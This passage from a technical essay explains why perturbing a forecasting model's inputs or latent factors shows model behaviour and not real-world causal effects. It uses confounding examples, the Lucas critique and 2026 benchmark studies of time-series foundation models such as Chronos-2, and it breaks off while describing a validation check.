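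The shift of 1.6 is correct as a forecast, because when confidence is one unit higher, income is on average 0.8 higher and spending is therefore 1.6 higher. These forecasts account for 80 percent of the variance in spending. More data of the same kind would bring the estimate closer to 1.6, not to 0. The fact that confidence comes before spending doesn't show that it affects spending, because income comes before both.

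If the forecaster also received income $u$, its best forecast would be $2u$, which does not depend on confidence $c$. An imperfect record of income reduces the weight on confidence but does not remove it. With tax data $w = u + n$, where $n$ is independent noise with variance 0.25, the best forecast is $\tfrac{8}{9}(c + w)$, so raising $c$ by 1 still shifts the forecast by 0.89.

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, give an example using real grades from schools in Portugal. A simple model predicts a maths grade 0.77 points higher for each extra point in Portuguese, on a scale from 0 to 20. They point out that this does not show whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve a student's maths. Students who work hard may do well in both subjects, for instance.

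### The barometer

Druzdzel and Simon (2013), in *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks*, use the example of a barometer. Anyone who knows its reading can predict the weather well without knowing which causes which. That knowledge becomes necessary when someone moves the needle by hand. In the do-notation, as *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) puts it for the same example,

$$P(\text{weather} \mid do(\text{reading} = r)) = P(\text{weather})$$

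A latent factor is like the barometer reading. The network computes it from data, and changing it affects only the later computation. Similarly, a forecaster who trusts an altered barometer reading will change the forecast, but altering the reading doesn't affect the weather.

This problem remains even when $X$ causes $Y$. In a second hypothetical world, people's actual confidence $x$ drives their spending, so $y = 2x$. The forecaster receives a survey score $c = x + e$, where $e$ is now survey error. If $x$ has variance 1 and $e$ has variance 0.25, survey scores and spending have the same joint distribution as confidence and spending in the first world. Training would therefore lead to the same best forecast, $1.6c$.

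| World | What changes | Forecast shift | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income drives both | People become one unit more confident | 1.6 | 0 |
| Confidence drives spending | People become one unit more confident | 1.6 | 2 |
| Confidence drives spending | The survey score rises by one, but people feel the same | 1.6 | 0 |

A change in the survey's wording could produce the last row. No one could tell these cases apart by studying the forecaster's weights or internal state, because the forecaster is the same in all of them and the cases differ only in how the world produced the data.

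### Many ways to raise the same quantity

"Raising $X$" may not specify a single change. Total cholesterol, for example, is mainly LDL and HDL cholesterol. One diet may raise the total by raising LDL and another by raising HDL, and the two diets may affect heart disease differently.

Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, give a general formula for linear systems. Let the aggregate be $A = \sum_j \alpha_j A_j$, and let $\beta_j$ be the effect of component $A_j$ on the outcome. If an action that raises $A$ by one raises component $j$ by $d_j$ on average, then

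$$\text{effect of the action} = \sum_j \beta_j d_j, \qquad \text{where } \sum_j \alpha_j d_j = 1$$

Suppose a unit of LDL raises a measure of heart risk by 2 and a unit of HDL lowers it by 1. Raising total cholesterol by one unit then changes the risk by +2 if the increase is all LDL, −1 if it is all HDL, and +0.5 if it is split equally. If LDL and HDL vary independently and by equal amounts in the data, a model given only the total will also have a slope of 0.5. That slope reflects the average mix in the data, which may not match the mix that any available diet produces.

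Spirtes and Scheines (2004) call such an effect ambiguous, as Tsao and colleagues report. Tsao and colleagues argue that every causal claim about an aggregate rests on an assumption, usually unstated, about how the aggregate's components change. The ambiguity disappears if every component has the same effect per unit it adds to the total, but then there is little need to consider the components separately.

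Even the direction of causation can depend on the action. In an example from *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), $X_1$ influences $Y_1$, while $Y_2$ influences $X_2$, and an analyst records only the averages $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$. Raising $\bar X$ through $X_1$ changes $\bar Y$, but raising it through $X_2$ does not, so the analyst can't say whether $\bar X$ causes $\bar Y$ without specifying how $\bar X$ is changed. Raising $\bar Y$ through $Y_2$ also changes $\bar X$.

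Latent factors are usually aggregates. An economist's real-activity factor, for example, may combine production, employment and retail sales. A tax cut, a lower interest rate and an export boom would each raise these in different proportions. Perturbing the factor produces one forecast shift, which need not match the effect of any of these three changes.

Some combinations of inputs cannot occur in the world. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) mentions models whose inputs include population, GDP and GDP per head. A researcher can raise one of these in the model while holding the other two fixed, but nobody could do this in an actual economy.

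### What counts as an intervention

The philosopher James Woodward set out conditions for an ideal intervention on $X$ with respect to $Y$. As White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, summarise them:

- The intervention alone determines the value of $X$.
- It breaks the links between $X$ and the usual causes of $X$.
- It changes $Y$, if at all, only by changing $X$.
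- It does not alter how $Y$ depends on causes that lie outside the path from $X$ to $Y$.

Setting a latent factor to a chosen value meets all four conditions if $X$ is the factor and $Y$ is the forecast. The researcher overrides the encoder's value and leaves the weights and inputs unchanged. White and d'Avila Garcez apply Woodward's theory this way to explain why a model made a prediction.

Real policies often break these conditions. Suppose the government in the first world tries to raise confidence with a tax rebate that adds one unit to income. Confidence rises by 1 and spending by 2, and an analyst could easily attribute the increase in spending to confidence. But the rebate raised spending through income, so it breaks the third condition. If the government also made borrowing easier, people might spend more of each extra unit of income, which would break the fourth.

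### Policies that change the mechanism

A policy can also alter the relationships a forecaster has learned. Druzdzel and Simon describe a small model of road safety with one equation per mechanism. Drunk driving affects the number of accidents, and accidents affect the share of the people involved who die. A mandatory seat belt law changes only the mechanism for deaths, so an analyst can revise that equation and keep the others.

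They then rewrite the model by adding two of its equations together. The new version has the same solution, but accidents and deaths now appear together in two equations, and it is no longer clear which one the law would change. Both versions forecast equally well under the old law. Training a neural network only to forecast doesn't require it to keep the mechanisms separate, so a researcher may find no single part to edit to represent the law.

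In economics, people's responses to a policy can change the mechanism that generates the data. Robert Lucas argued in 1976, in what is now called the Lucas critique, that people base their decisions partly on the policy they expect. A new policy therefore changes those decisions, and patterns found in past data may no longer hold.

Suppose employment rises by 2 units for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what firms expected. For decades, inflation varies unpredictably around 2 percent, and firms expect 2 percent. A forecasting model learns that employment is 2 units higher when inflation is one point higher. This relationship is not confounded, and 2 units is the real effect of a one-point surprise increase. The central bank then announces that it will keep inflation at 3 percent. Firms now expect 3 percent, so the surprise disappears and employment stays where it was, but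 the model still predicts a 2-unit increase.

Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, distinguish two ways for a central bank to follow a planned path of interest rates. It can surprise the public in every period, or it can announce the path in advance. The first assumes that people keep expecting the old policy, which becomes hard to believe if the changes are large or last long. Following earlier work, Kitagawa and Martinalli consider surprising the public a sensible approach for modest changes over short periods.

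They applied both approaches to US monetary policy, choosing interest rates for eight quarters from the start of 2006. The surprise approach required large surprises several quarters in a row, which makes its assumption less credible. Under one decision rule, which treats the estimated responses as exact, the recommended path had a different shape and sign if the bank would announce it in advance. A small one-time push to a forecasting model's policy factor is therefore easier to defend as a guide to policy than a sustained push, though confounding can still make it wrong.

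The atmosphere does not respond to announcements, so the Lucas critique does not apply to storms. The gap between model and world remains, however. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) addresses the task of using a learned weather model to find an intervention that reduces rain in a chosen region. It looks for a change $\delta$ to the atmosphere one step ahead that minimises a loss based on rainfall at a later step:

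$$\min_{\delta^{t+1}}\ \mathcal L\big(\mathcal P_R[\hat X^{t+T}]\big)$$

Here $\hat X^{t+T}$ is the forecast state of the atmosphere at the target time, and $\mathcal P_R$ picks out precipitation in the region $R$. The one-step delay allows time to set up the intervention. Because $\delta$ changes atmospheric variables instead of a latent factor, it is clearer what someone would have to do in the real world. But the rainfall in the formula is still a forecast, so we would need other evidence that real rain would respond the same way.

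### Effects that the test holds fixed

If raising $X$ would change other quantities that also affect $Y$, holding the corresponding factors fixed removes part of the real effect. Loftus and colleagues illustrate this with parental income $P$, school funding $F$ and graduates' starting salaries $S$. Leaving out random noise, their invented world is

$$F = 2P^3, \qquad S = F - P^2$$

When parental income $P$ is 1, funding is 2 and the salary is 1. If $P$ rises to 1.2 and funding stays at 2, the salary falls by 0.44, to 0.56. If funding responds to the change in $P$, it rises to 3.456 and the salary rises by 1.02. A forecaster that had learned the salary equation perfectly would therefore forecast a lower salary when a researcher raised only parental income, although higher parental income raises salaries here.

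A partial dependence plot, a common tool, shows a model's average prediction as one input changes and the others keep their recorded values. Loftus and colleagues prove that the plot therefore leaves out any effect that passes through the other inputs. It can also get the remaining effect wrong. In their example, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) predicted higher salaries for higher parental income with funding held fixed, although the true salary equation gives lower ones.

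Advice based on a prediction can fail for the same reason. White and d'Avila Garcez describe a loan applicant with an income of \$32,000 whom a model would have accepted at \$35,000 if only income changed. If the applicant changes jobs to earn more, other inputs to the model may change too, such as time with the current employer. The model might then reject the applicant even at \$35,000.

The propagated version of the test, which lets the other factors respond, does not fully solve this problem. It still holds those factors fixed when $X$ is pushed, so it leaves out any effect $X$ has on them within the same month. At later steps they respond through links the model learned from past data, and a common cause can distort those links just as it distorted the spending forecast.

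Loftus and colleagues propose adding a second model that describes how the inputs affect one another. When a researcher changes one input, the second model calculates how the others would change, and the forecasting model then makes its prediction from all of them. This shows how the forecast would respond to a realistic change. The method depends on causal assumptions about the inputs that the forecasting model cannot provide, and its result is still a predicted salary, not an actual one.

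### When the two answers agree

Sometimes a change in the model does give the effect of a change in the world. Freiesleben and colleagues describe one case that uses only ordinary data. Let $Z$ be a set of recorded variables that includes every common cause of $X$ and $Y$ and nothing that $X$ affects. Then

$$\mathbb E[Y \mid do(X = x)] = \sum_z \mathbb E[Y \mid X = x, Z = z]\, P(Z = z)$$

This is the adjustment formula, which averages the outcome at $X = x$ over the usual distribution of $Z$. A partial dependence plot does the same with the model's predictions, so it gives the real effect if the model predicts the average outcome correctly for every combination of $X$ and $Z$.

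For example, suppose confidence does affect spending, so $y = 2u + c$. If the forecaster receives both income and confidence, its best forecast is $2u + c$, and raising confidence by one shifts the forecast by 1, which is the real effect. If it receives only confidence, the same change shifts its best forecast by 2.6, because confidence also predicts income.

Freiesleben and colleagues describe another case, in which the predictors are causally independent of one another and all affect the outcome. The condition must also exclude unrecorded common causes of a predictor and the outcome. In the model without income, for example, confidence is the only predictor and does affect spending, but the slope of 2.6 is still wrong. A third option is to train the model on data that include interventions, so that it learns relationships that stay the same under them.

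A latent factor needs more than an ordinary input, because the network computes it. For its forecast shift to equal the total effect of an action that raises $X$, it is enough that:

- the factor measures $X$ without error, on a known scale;
- the other factors capture all common causes of $X$ and $Y$, and none of them is an effect of $X$;
- the forecast equals the true average of $Y$ for the states before and after the push;
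- the action meets Woodward's conditions, and the relationships in the data still hold after it.

The two answers can also agree by luck, when separate errors cancel. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) similarly concludes that, for a family of statistical models, good prediction is a safe guide to explanation only if the models are sufficiently consistent with the true causal structure. Forecast accuracy cannot establish that consistency, since the same forecaster was optimal in both confidence worlds.

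Training for accuracy can even remove a real cause from the model. Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) splits a model's expected squared error into unavoidable noise, squared bias from using the wrong equation, and variance from estimating the equation on limited data. A wrong equation, such as one that omits a real cause, can forecast better than the right one if it reduces variance by more than it adds in squared bias.

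Suppose confidence has variance 1, is unrelated to the other inputs and raises spending by 1 per unit. With 40 months of data and a noise variance of 80, estimating this effect adds about $80/40 = 2$ to the expected squared error, while leaving confidence out adds only 1. The model without confidence therefore forecasts better, and changing confidence does not shift its forecast, although the real effect is 1 per unit. So a shift of zero is not evidence that an action would have no effect.

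### Uses that need no claim about the world

Many questions are only about the forecasting model itself, and a model-internal counterfactual is the right tool for answering them. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish auditing a model from using it to learn about the world. An auditor may want to know how a model behaves on combinations of inputs that never occur, but a scientist needs properties of the model that correspond to something real.

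*Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, by Gu and Last, identified the mesh-locked features in GraphCast partly by shifting the whole atmosphere east or west by five angles between 45 and 270 degrees. Features that respond to the weather should move with it, while features tied to the mesh should stay in place. Six features stayed in place clearly enough at all five angles. Such a shift could not happen on Earth, but it can still show what activates a feature.

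Model-internal counterfactuals are also useful for debugging. In the first confidence world, where the forecast shift is 1.6, the forecast will be 1.6 too high on average if a campaign raises confidence by one unit without raising income. An analyst needs outside knowledge to know that the real effect is zero, and the perturbation test or an equivalent calculation to know the size of the error. The analyst could then add income to the inputs, retrain the model and check that the shift disappears.

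Freiesleben and colleagues call trying to learn about the world from single parts of a network "a hopeless enterprise", partly because changing a part associated with some concept generally does not have the expected effect on the prediction. In the GraphCast experiments, however, returning the convection and vorticity features to quiet levels did weaken the forecast storms. This result counts against that reason, but it is evidence only about GraphCast.

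A forecast shift can still suggest what to investigate. Shmueli argues that predictive models can pick up complex patterns that existing theories miss, and so lead to new causal hypotheses. Gu and Last suggest that features active around extreme weather could point to possible precursors, which researchers would then test against observations and physical theory. For the spending model, a large shift might justify an experiment on confidence, though in the first world the experiment would show no effect.

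Some researchers already word their claims this carefully. Gu and Last say that their interventions show "causal leverage within GraphCast's computation". SHAP is a widely used tool for dividing a prediction among a model's inputs. In an article in its documentation, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues recommend such tools for explaining what a model does and finding problems with it, but caution against assuming that the tools also show what decision makers should change to get a different outcome. An accurate report on the confidence factor would say that raising the factor by one unit raises the model's spending forecast by 1.6, which is true in both confidence worlds. It would be false in both to say that raising confidence itself by one unit raises spending by 1.6.

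## Checking a model's answers against known interventions

The confidence example had a known answer because its equations were given. In 2026 several researchers tested trained forecasting models on the same principle, using simulated or laboratory systems in which they knew how changing one quantity affects another.

These tests change an input rather than a latent factor. Some forecasting models accept covariates, which are extra series supplied alongside the one to forecast. The user can fill in future values for them, such as next month's planned prices. Subtracting the forecast under one plan from the forecast under another gives the model's predicted effect of switching from the first plan to the second.

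An input suits this kind of test because it has a known meaning and someone can set it. Changing an input also moves many latent factors at once, so the error sizes below do not apply to any single factor. The cause of the errors does apply to single factors, because a network trained on observed data computes its factors in order to forecast, and it learns which outcomes usually accompany its inputs. If changing the price input gives the wrong effect on sales, there is no reason to expect a better answer from perturbing a factor that represents price.

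### A simulated system and the confounding gap

Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, simulated a control $X$, which someone might set, an outcome $Y$, and a common cause $Z$:

$$Z_t = 0.6\,Z_{t-1} + \varepsilon^z_t, \qquad X_t = 0.5\,X_{t-1} + \alpha Z_{t-1} + \varepsilon^x_t$$
$$Y_t = 0.5\,Y_{t-1} + \beta X_t + \gamma Z_{t-1} + \varepsilon^y_t$$

The noise terms are independent and have variance 1. Raising $X_t$ by one raises $Y_t$ by $\beta$, which is 1 in the main experiment.

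Bai generated histories from this system in two ways. In the observational version $\alpha$ is positive, so $Z$ drives both $X$ and $Y$. In the randomised version $\alpha$ is zero, and $X$ varies independently of $Z$, as it would in an experiment. Each model received 512 steps of history and forecast the next 64, once with a given future path for $X$ and once with that path raised by one standard deviation. The forecast shift at the first step, divided by the size of the rise, is the model's estimate $b$ of the effect. The confounding gap compares the average estimates from the two kinds of history:

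$$\mathrm{CG} = \mathbb E_{\text{observational}}[b] - \mathbb E_{\text{randomised}}[b]$$

A model that estimates the true effect gives the same answer in both cases, so its gap is zero. If a model estimates the association instead, the gap is the part of its answer due to confounding. For example, with $\alpha = \gamma = 1$, the equations imply that when $X$ is one unit higher, the preceding $Z$ is on average 0.43 higher. A model that infers $Z$ from $X$ therefore gives an effect of 1.43 after an observational history and 1 after a randomised one, a gap of 0.43.

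Computing the gap requires both kinds of history, but not the value of $\beta$. A gap of zero can also mean that the model ignores $X$. TimesFM-2.5, a Google forecaster, handles only one series unless the user adds a separate covariate layer. Without that layer, its gap is exactly zero because changing $X$ does not change its forecast.

### Why training on observed data gives associations

Training with squared error pushes a forecaster towards the average outcome in cases like the present one, $\mathbb E[Y \mid c, X = x]$, where $c$ is everything else the model receives. Subtracting two such forecasts gives

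$$\mathbb E[Y \mid c, X = x + \delta] - \mathbb E[Y \mid c, X = x] = \text{effect of raising } X \text{ by } \delta + \mathcal B$$

The term $\mathcal B$ is what a higher $X$ indicates about causes of $Y$ that the forecast does not otherwise take into account. Bai proves that $\mathcal B$ is zero if the variables used in the forecast meet the condition for the adjustment formula. In the simulated system, the user has to supply $Z$ and the model has to use it. The user can instead train the model on data in which $X$ is random, because the association between $X$ and $Y$ is then the same as the effect of $X$ on $Y$.

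The proof is about an ideal forecaster, and the experiment measures how real networks compare. Bai tested three conditions: $Z$ hidden, only its past supplied, and both its past and future supplied. When only the past is available, a higher path for $X$ still predicts a higher future $Z$, so the association returns. According to the published equations, this should not affect the first step, where $Y$ depends on the last recorded $Z$, but Bai's reference calculation estimates $Z$ from $X$ there too. A model with a gap at that step is failing to use a value in its own input, which is a worse failure than the reference calculation implies.

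### Results for four models

Bai tested four models: Chronos-2, the successor to Chronos; TiRex-2, a recurrent network; TabPFN-TS, which treats forecasting as prediction from table rows; and TimesFM-2.5 with its covariate layer. Bai used an ordinary least-squares regression fitted to each history as the reference. The first column of numbers below shows how much a model's gap grows for each one-unit increase in the least-squares gap.

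| Model | Gap per unit of least-squares gap, $Z$ hidden | Gap left when $Z$'s future is supplied | Estimate from randomised history, $Z$ hidden | Same, $Z$'s future supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.64 | 58% | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| TiRex-2 | 1.34 | 107% | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.00 | 89% | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with covariates | 1.26 | 88% | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Least squares | 1.00 | 0% | 0.92 | 1.00 |

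With $Z$ hidden, no method could have removed the gap, but three of the models did worse than least squares. Bai attributes the excess to these models behaving more like a regression of $Y$ on $X$ alone, whereas least squares also includes the previous value of $Y$. Because all three series are persistent, a high $X$ today usually follows high values of $Z$ and $Y$, so the slope of that regression also reflects past confounding. Measured against that slope, the three models' figures fall to between 0.95 and 1.17.

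Supplying only the past of $Z$ hardly helped. The average gap of Chronos-2 went from 0.77 to 0.73, and that of TiRex-2 stayed at 0.62. Supplying the future of $Z$ removed the gap for least squares but not for any of the four networks. It also lowered TiRex-2's estimate from randomised histories to 0.63, apparently because the model relied on the strong new covariate at the expense of the control.

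More history did not solve the problem either. With 2,048 steps and $Z$ hidden, Chronos-2 still had a gap of 0.98 on the nine most confounded settings. Bai also set $\beta$ to zero, so that $X$ had no effect. After observational histories that included the past of $Z$, Chronos-2's forecasts still implied an effect of 0.47, close to the 0.42 that least squares predicts. After randomised histories, they correctly implied an effect of zero.

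One could object that observational data often cannot determine the effect, so the models had no right answer to find. Bai tested this with pairs of systems that have no time structure. For one such pair, with $Z$ and the noise in $X$ both of variance 1, the equations are:

$$\text{A:}\quad X = Z + \varepsilon^x, \quad Y = X + Z + \varepsilon^y$$
$$\text{B:}\quad X = Z + \varepsilon^x, \quad Y = 3Z + \varepsilon^y$$

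Raising $X$ by one raises $Y$ by 1 in A and by 0 in B. In both, $Y$ is on average 1.5 higher when $X$ is one unit higher, and with a suitable noise variance in each system, the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ is the same. Without $Z$, a model is therefore correct to give the same answer for A and B. Once $Z$ is available, including its future values, the data determine the effect, and least squares recovers the full difference between the members of a pair. Chronos-2 recovered 75 percent of it and TiRex-2 34 percent, so both failed to use some of the available information.

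### A wind tunnel and a light tunnel

Bai repeated the test on two physical systems in which the equipment sets the controls at random. In a wind tunnel, $X$ is the load on the intake fan, $Z$ is the load on the exhaust fan, and $Y$ is the air pressure downwind. In a light tunnel, $X$ and $Z$ are the currents of red and green lamps, and $Y$ is the reading of a colour sensor. Because the controls move independently, a regression on all the data gives the true effects, 16.4 and 1.87. But within a window of 576 steps, two randomly wandering controls often drift together by chance, which creates confounding of varying strength.

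The models' errors looked different here. In the light tunnel, Chronos-2 predicted 56 to 84 percent of the true effect. In the wind tunnel, Chronos-2 predicted 33 to 47 percent and TiRex-2 about 20 percent, and neither model's answer varied much with the confounding in the window. Bai interprets this as insensitivity to the covariate, not successful adjustment for the confounding.

A weak response can still have a smaller error than an unstable estimate. When only the past of $Z$ was available, the typical error was 11.3 for Chronos-2 and 34.8 for least squares, whose slopes varied widely from window to window. Always predicting no effect would give an error of 16.4. When the future of $Z$ was supplied, the error fell to 7.9 for least squares but only to 10.5 for Chronos-2.

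### Damped responses in engineering systems

Won (2026), in *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models*, studied weak responses using simulated machines, such as a mass on a spring pushed by an outside force. For each history, Won changed the future force in six ways, including doubling and removing it, and compared the predicted change in movement with the exact change. The force was random, so there was no confounding.

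Chronos-2 predicted changes in the right direction but at only 0.33 to 0.80 of their true size. The shape was also wrong in ways that rescaling could not have corrected. For a simple oscillator, the predicted response to a brief pulse correlated at 0.69 with the true response. Even with 8,192 steps of history, the error was 57 percent of the true effect. A standard linear model from engineering, which predicts the next movement from recent movements and forces, had an error of 2 percent with 256 steps.

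TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS barely responded because of how they receive covariates. TimesFM-2.5's covariate layer relates the output at each step only to the input at the same step, so a push at one step cannot affect movement at later steps. When Won added 32 delayed copies of the input, the model's response rose to between 0.81 and 1.08 of the true size, though its shape remained poor. A forecast that barely moves may therefore reflect the model's input layer rather than what the network has learned.

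The two studies show why the size of a response is a poor test of its correctness. Chronos-2 responds too weakly to a random input and too strongly to a confounded one. If damping reduced a true effect of 1 to 0.7 and confounding added 0.3, the estimate would be correct for that history, but for a randomised one it would be 0.7.

### Sales forecasts and price effects

In *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (Hong, Hwang and Shankar, 2026), the control is a retail price. Let $q$ be units sold, $p$ the price and $\xi$ demand conditions that the records omit, such as a local event. In a simple version,

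$$\log q = \beta \log p + \xi + \varepsilon, \qquad \log p = -\delta\,\xi + \nu$$

Here $\delta$ is how strongly the retailer cuts prices when demand is high, and $\varepsilon$ and $\nu$ are independent noise. The covariance of $\log q$ with $\log p$ is $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(\log p) - \delta\,\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$. Dividing by $\mathrm{Var}(\log p)$ gives the slope that a forecasting model learns:

$$\beta - \delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}{\mathrm{Var}(\log p)}$$

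Suppose the true effect is $\beta = -2$, with $\delta = 0.3$, $\mathrm{Var}(\xi) = 1$ and $\mathrm{Var}(\log p) = 0.25$. The fitted slope is then $-2 - 0.3/0.25 = -3.2$. For a 10 percent price rise, the model predicts a 26 percent fall in sales, but the actual fall would be 17 percent.

The wrong slope, −3.2, gives better forecasts than the true slope, −2. Hidden demand leaves an error variance of 1 in $\log q$ with the true slope but only 0.64 with the wrong one, because a low price is a sign of high demand. Selecting models by forecast error therefore favours the wrong slope.

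Hong and colleagues' first experiment used supermarket records for snack crackers and breakfast cereals to test whether models predict lower sales after a 10 percent price rise. It checked only the direction of the change because the records do not show what sales would have been at another price. For crackers, Chronos-2 had the lowest forecast error (0.368) but got the direction right on only 83 percent of rows. Double machine learning, an econometric method, had a forecast error of 0.463 and got the direction right on every row. For cereals, Chronos-2 had the highest forecast error but got the direction right on 94 percent of rows, more than any other forecasting model.

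These results show that a model can forecast accurately and still predict the wrong direction of change, but they are weaker evidence for the mechanism in the formula. Discounts in high-demand weeks make the slope too steep, not positive, so something else must explain the predictions of higher sales. The econometric method's perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because the method estimates one set of price effects for all products, and getting those signs right once can make every row right.

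The second experiment used a simulated market of 40 facial-tissue products in 731 stores. Hong and colleagues built each market twice with the same random draws, once with discounts that deepen when demand is high and once without that link. They gave several models for tabular data anywhere from 100 store-weeks of records to the full 102,340, though some models could not take the full set. In the market with the link, which confounds price with demand, more data generally improved the forecasts, but the error in the predicted price effect stayed flat or grew. In the other market, both errors generally fell. This fits the formula, which has no term for sample size.

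The third experiment added instruments, recorded quantities that shift the price but affect sales only through it. The models received either the raw instruments or residuals, the part of the price that the instruments and other inputs do not explain. The results for two of the tabular models in the confounded market were:

| Added to the inputs | TabPFN, forecast error | TabPFN, price-effect error | TabICLv2, forecast error | TabICLv2, price-effect error |
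|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.353 | 0.094 | 0.409 | 0.077 |
| Residuals | 0.325 | 0.052 | 0.381 | 0.052 |
| Raw instruments | 0.329 | 0.193 | 0.354 | 0.179 |

With raw instruments, both models scored worse than the 0.144 they would have got by predicting that a price change has no effect, even though their forecasts improved. The simple version of the market can explain this. If a recorded cost accounts for 0.12 of the 0.25 price variance, the remaining variance among weeks with the same cost is 0.13, and a larger share of it reflects hidden demand. The fitted slope becomes $-2 - 0.3/0.13 = -4.3$, while the error variance from demand falls from 0.64 to 0.31.

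Confounding was a major source of error for TabPFN but not for Chronos-2. TabPFN's price-effect error was 65 percent of the error from predicting no change in the market with confounding and 31 percent in the market without it, while Chronos-2's was about 58 percent in both. CCPFN, which was trained specifically to estimate causal effects, did no better than the forecasting models. It was trained on data in which the inputs include every common cause of price and sales, which is not the case here.

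### When forecast accuracy is informative

Won reached an apparently opposite conclusion. Across models and simulated machines, forecast error and error in the predicted effect had a rank correlation of 0.92. The results differ because the inputs vary in different ways. A random force is unrelated to the other causes of movement, so a model has to get the response right to forecast well. When price follows demand, a model can forecast well by getting the response to price wrong. Forecast accuracy is therefore good evidence about effects only when the input varies independently of the outcome's other causes.

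Results on an outside benchmark agree with this. *DoTime* (Thumm, Anthony and Chen, 2026) provides simulated systems with exact answers, some with hidden common causes. Bai ran Chronos-2 on 12,150 cases from it. Chronos-2 forecast the outcome's level more accurately than a plain regression did (normalised squared error of 0.44 against 0.57), but it got the direction of the effect right less often (68 percent of cases against 77 percent).

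Even without confounding, a model that passes a test within the range of input values it has seen may still fail outside that range. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) adds known effects of up to five covariates to simulated series from data centres, power grids, traffic and water networks. It measures skill as the reduction in error compared with repeating the last value. Models' skill ranged from 48 to 85 percent when a future event repeated past covariate values, and from −7 to 50 percent when it went beyond them. The language model Claude Opus 4.8, which received the numbers as text, had the highest skill in both cases, but its skill on the unseen values fell from 75 percent with one covariate to 19 percent with five.

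### Reading the effect from the internal state

Bai also looked for the true effect inside the networks using linear probes, which are simple regressions from a network's internal state to a quantity of interest. Bai ran Chronos-2 on 600 histories, half observational and half randomised, with true effects between −1.5 and 1.5, and trained probes on the resulting states, which Bai calls embeddings. On held-out histories, the probes predicted the true effect with an $R^2$ of 0.80 for randomised histories and 0.71 for observational ones. For TiRex-2 the figures were 0.90 and 0.86. Other probes correctly identified whether $X$ had varied at random in 96 percent of cases for Chronos-2 and 94 percent for TiRex-2.

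Chronos-2's state contains a clear sign that the history is confounded, but its forecasts make little use of it and shift as if the association were the effect. This is the paper's most important result for anyone who studies latent factors, because a factor could track the true effect of price closely across histories while the forecast still responds to price by the wrong amount.

The probes give less certain evidence about the effect itself. In this design, the true effect varies much more than the confounding does. By the least-squares formula, confounding adds between about 0.17 and 0.73 to the association, so a probe that recovered only the confounded association and subtracted the average amount added would reach an $R^2$ of about 0.94. A score of 0.71 therefore does not prove that the state separates effect from association. In Chronos-2, the probes could not recover the size of the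 confounding ($R^2$ of −0.03). A sharper test would train probes on the matched pairs described earlier, where the association between $X$ and $Y$ is the same and only the effect differs.

Simple regression statistics from the same histories identify the type of history 99.8 percent of the time, so the network did not have to work out the information about randomisation. Bai concludes that the encoder preserves this information without computing the effect.

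Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, found a similar separation without any confounding. They generated pairs of histories that shared their noise and differed in one known property, such as the slope of a trend or the frequency of a cycle. In 42 of 63 combinations of model and property, probes came within 5 percent of the best achievable correlation. But the typical forecast moved only 0.46 times as far in the correct direction as that of a reference forecaster that knew the equations. In 20 of those 42 combinations, the forecast moved less than half as far as the reference, and in five it moved in the wrong direction.

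### Retraining on randomised data

If the training data cause the problem, changing them should help. Bai generated 3,000 series in which $X$ was random and trained Chronos-2 on them for another 2,000 steps with its usual forecasting objective. The training took five to eight minutes on a laptop's graphics processor. The gap fell by about 80 percent, but forecast error on 200 ordinary hourly series rose by a mean of 47 percent and a median of 10 percent.

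Won had found the same trade-off. A 26-minute retraining on simulated machines raised the size of Chronos-2's responses to 0.83–0.96 of the true size, but its error on hourly series rose from 0.69 to 0.89. Classical engineering models were still clearly better on three of four measured systems.

Bai found that most of the average increase in forecast error came from the network forgetting its original training data. Mixing in 4,500 artificial series of the kind used to train the first Chronos, and adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, solved much of the problem. Over three runs, this version cut the gap by 52 percent when only the past of $Z$ was available and by 61 percent when its future was supplied. Forecast error rose by 1.4 percent on average and 2.9 percent for the median series. Both results met targets Bai had set in advance. But Bai chose this version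 after comparing some twenty variants on the same test series, so error may rise somewhat more on other series.

The version that needs fewer resources removes most of the gap in excess of ordinary regression's. When $X$ had no effect, the model still estimated an effect of 0.41, compared with 0.47 before. On the matched pairs, it recovered only 61 percent of the difference, down from 75 percent. Its response was still too weak in the wind tunnel and was now too strong in the light tunnel.

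The model's answers also depend on which systems are used for retraining. When Bai used only systems with positive effects, the model learned to predict a positive effect and gave 0.24 for a control with no effect, even after a randomised history. Including systems with zero and negative effects removed this error. *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models* (Thumm and Chen, 2026) extends this approach by generating varied systems, each with and without an intervention, to train a network from scratch. So far, Thumm and Chen have reported only a small proof of concept.

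### Building the check for a latent factor

Chang and Kim's impulse-response test, described earlier, checks learned innovations against a simulated truth. A similar check can work for any forecaster that accepts simulated series, and its design can draw on the studies above.

The check first needs a set of matched histories. In the two-factor example, one can generate a series twice with the same noise, except that the innovation $u_1$ is one unit higher at the last step in the second run. The average difference between the two futures (1.9, 1.67 and 1.41) is the true response. The difference in the learned factor between the two histories gives the size of the push on that factor that corresponds to this change. The change should stay within the range of the training data. DoTime has an option for this that limits an intervention to three standard deviations from the variable's earlier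 mean.

The next step is to run both histories through the model, then rerun the first with only the learned factor perturbed. If the second history shifts the forecast correctly but perturbing the factor does not, the model responds to the change through other parts of its state. If neither shifts the forecast correctly, the model has not learned the effect in a usable form.

Two numbers can compare a forecast shift $\hat\Delta_h$ with the true response $\Delta_h$ over all steps ahead:

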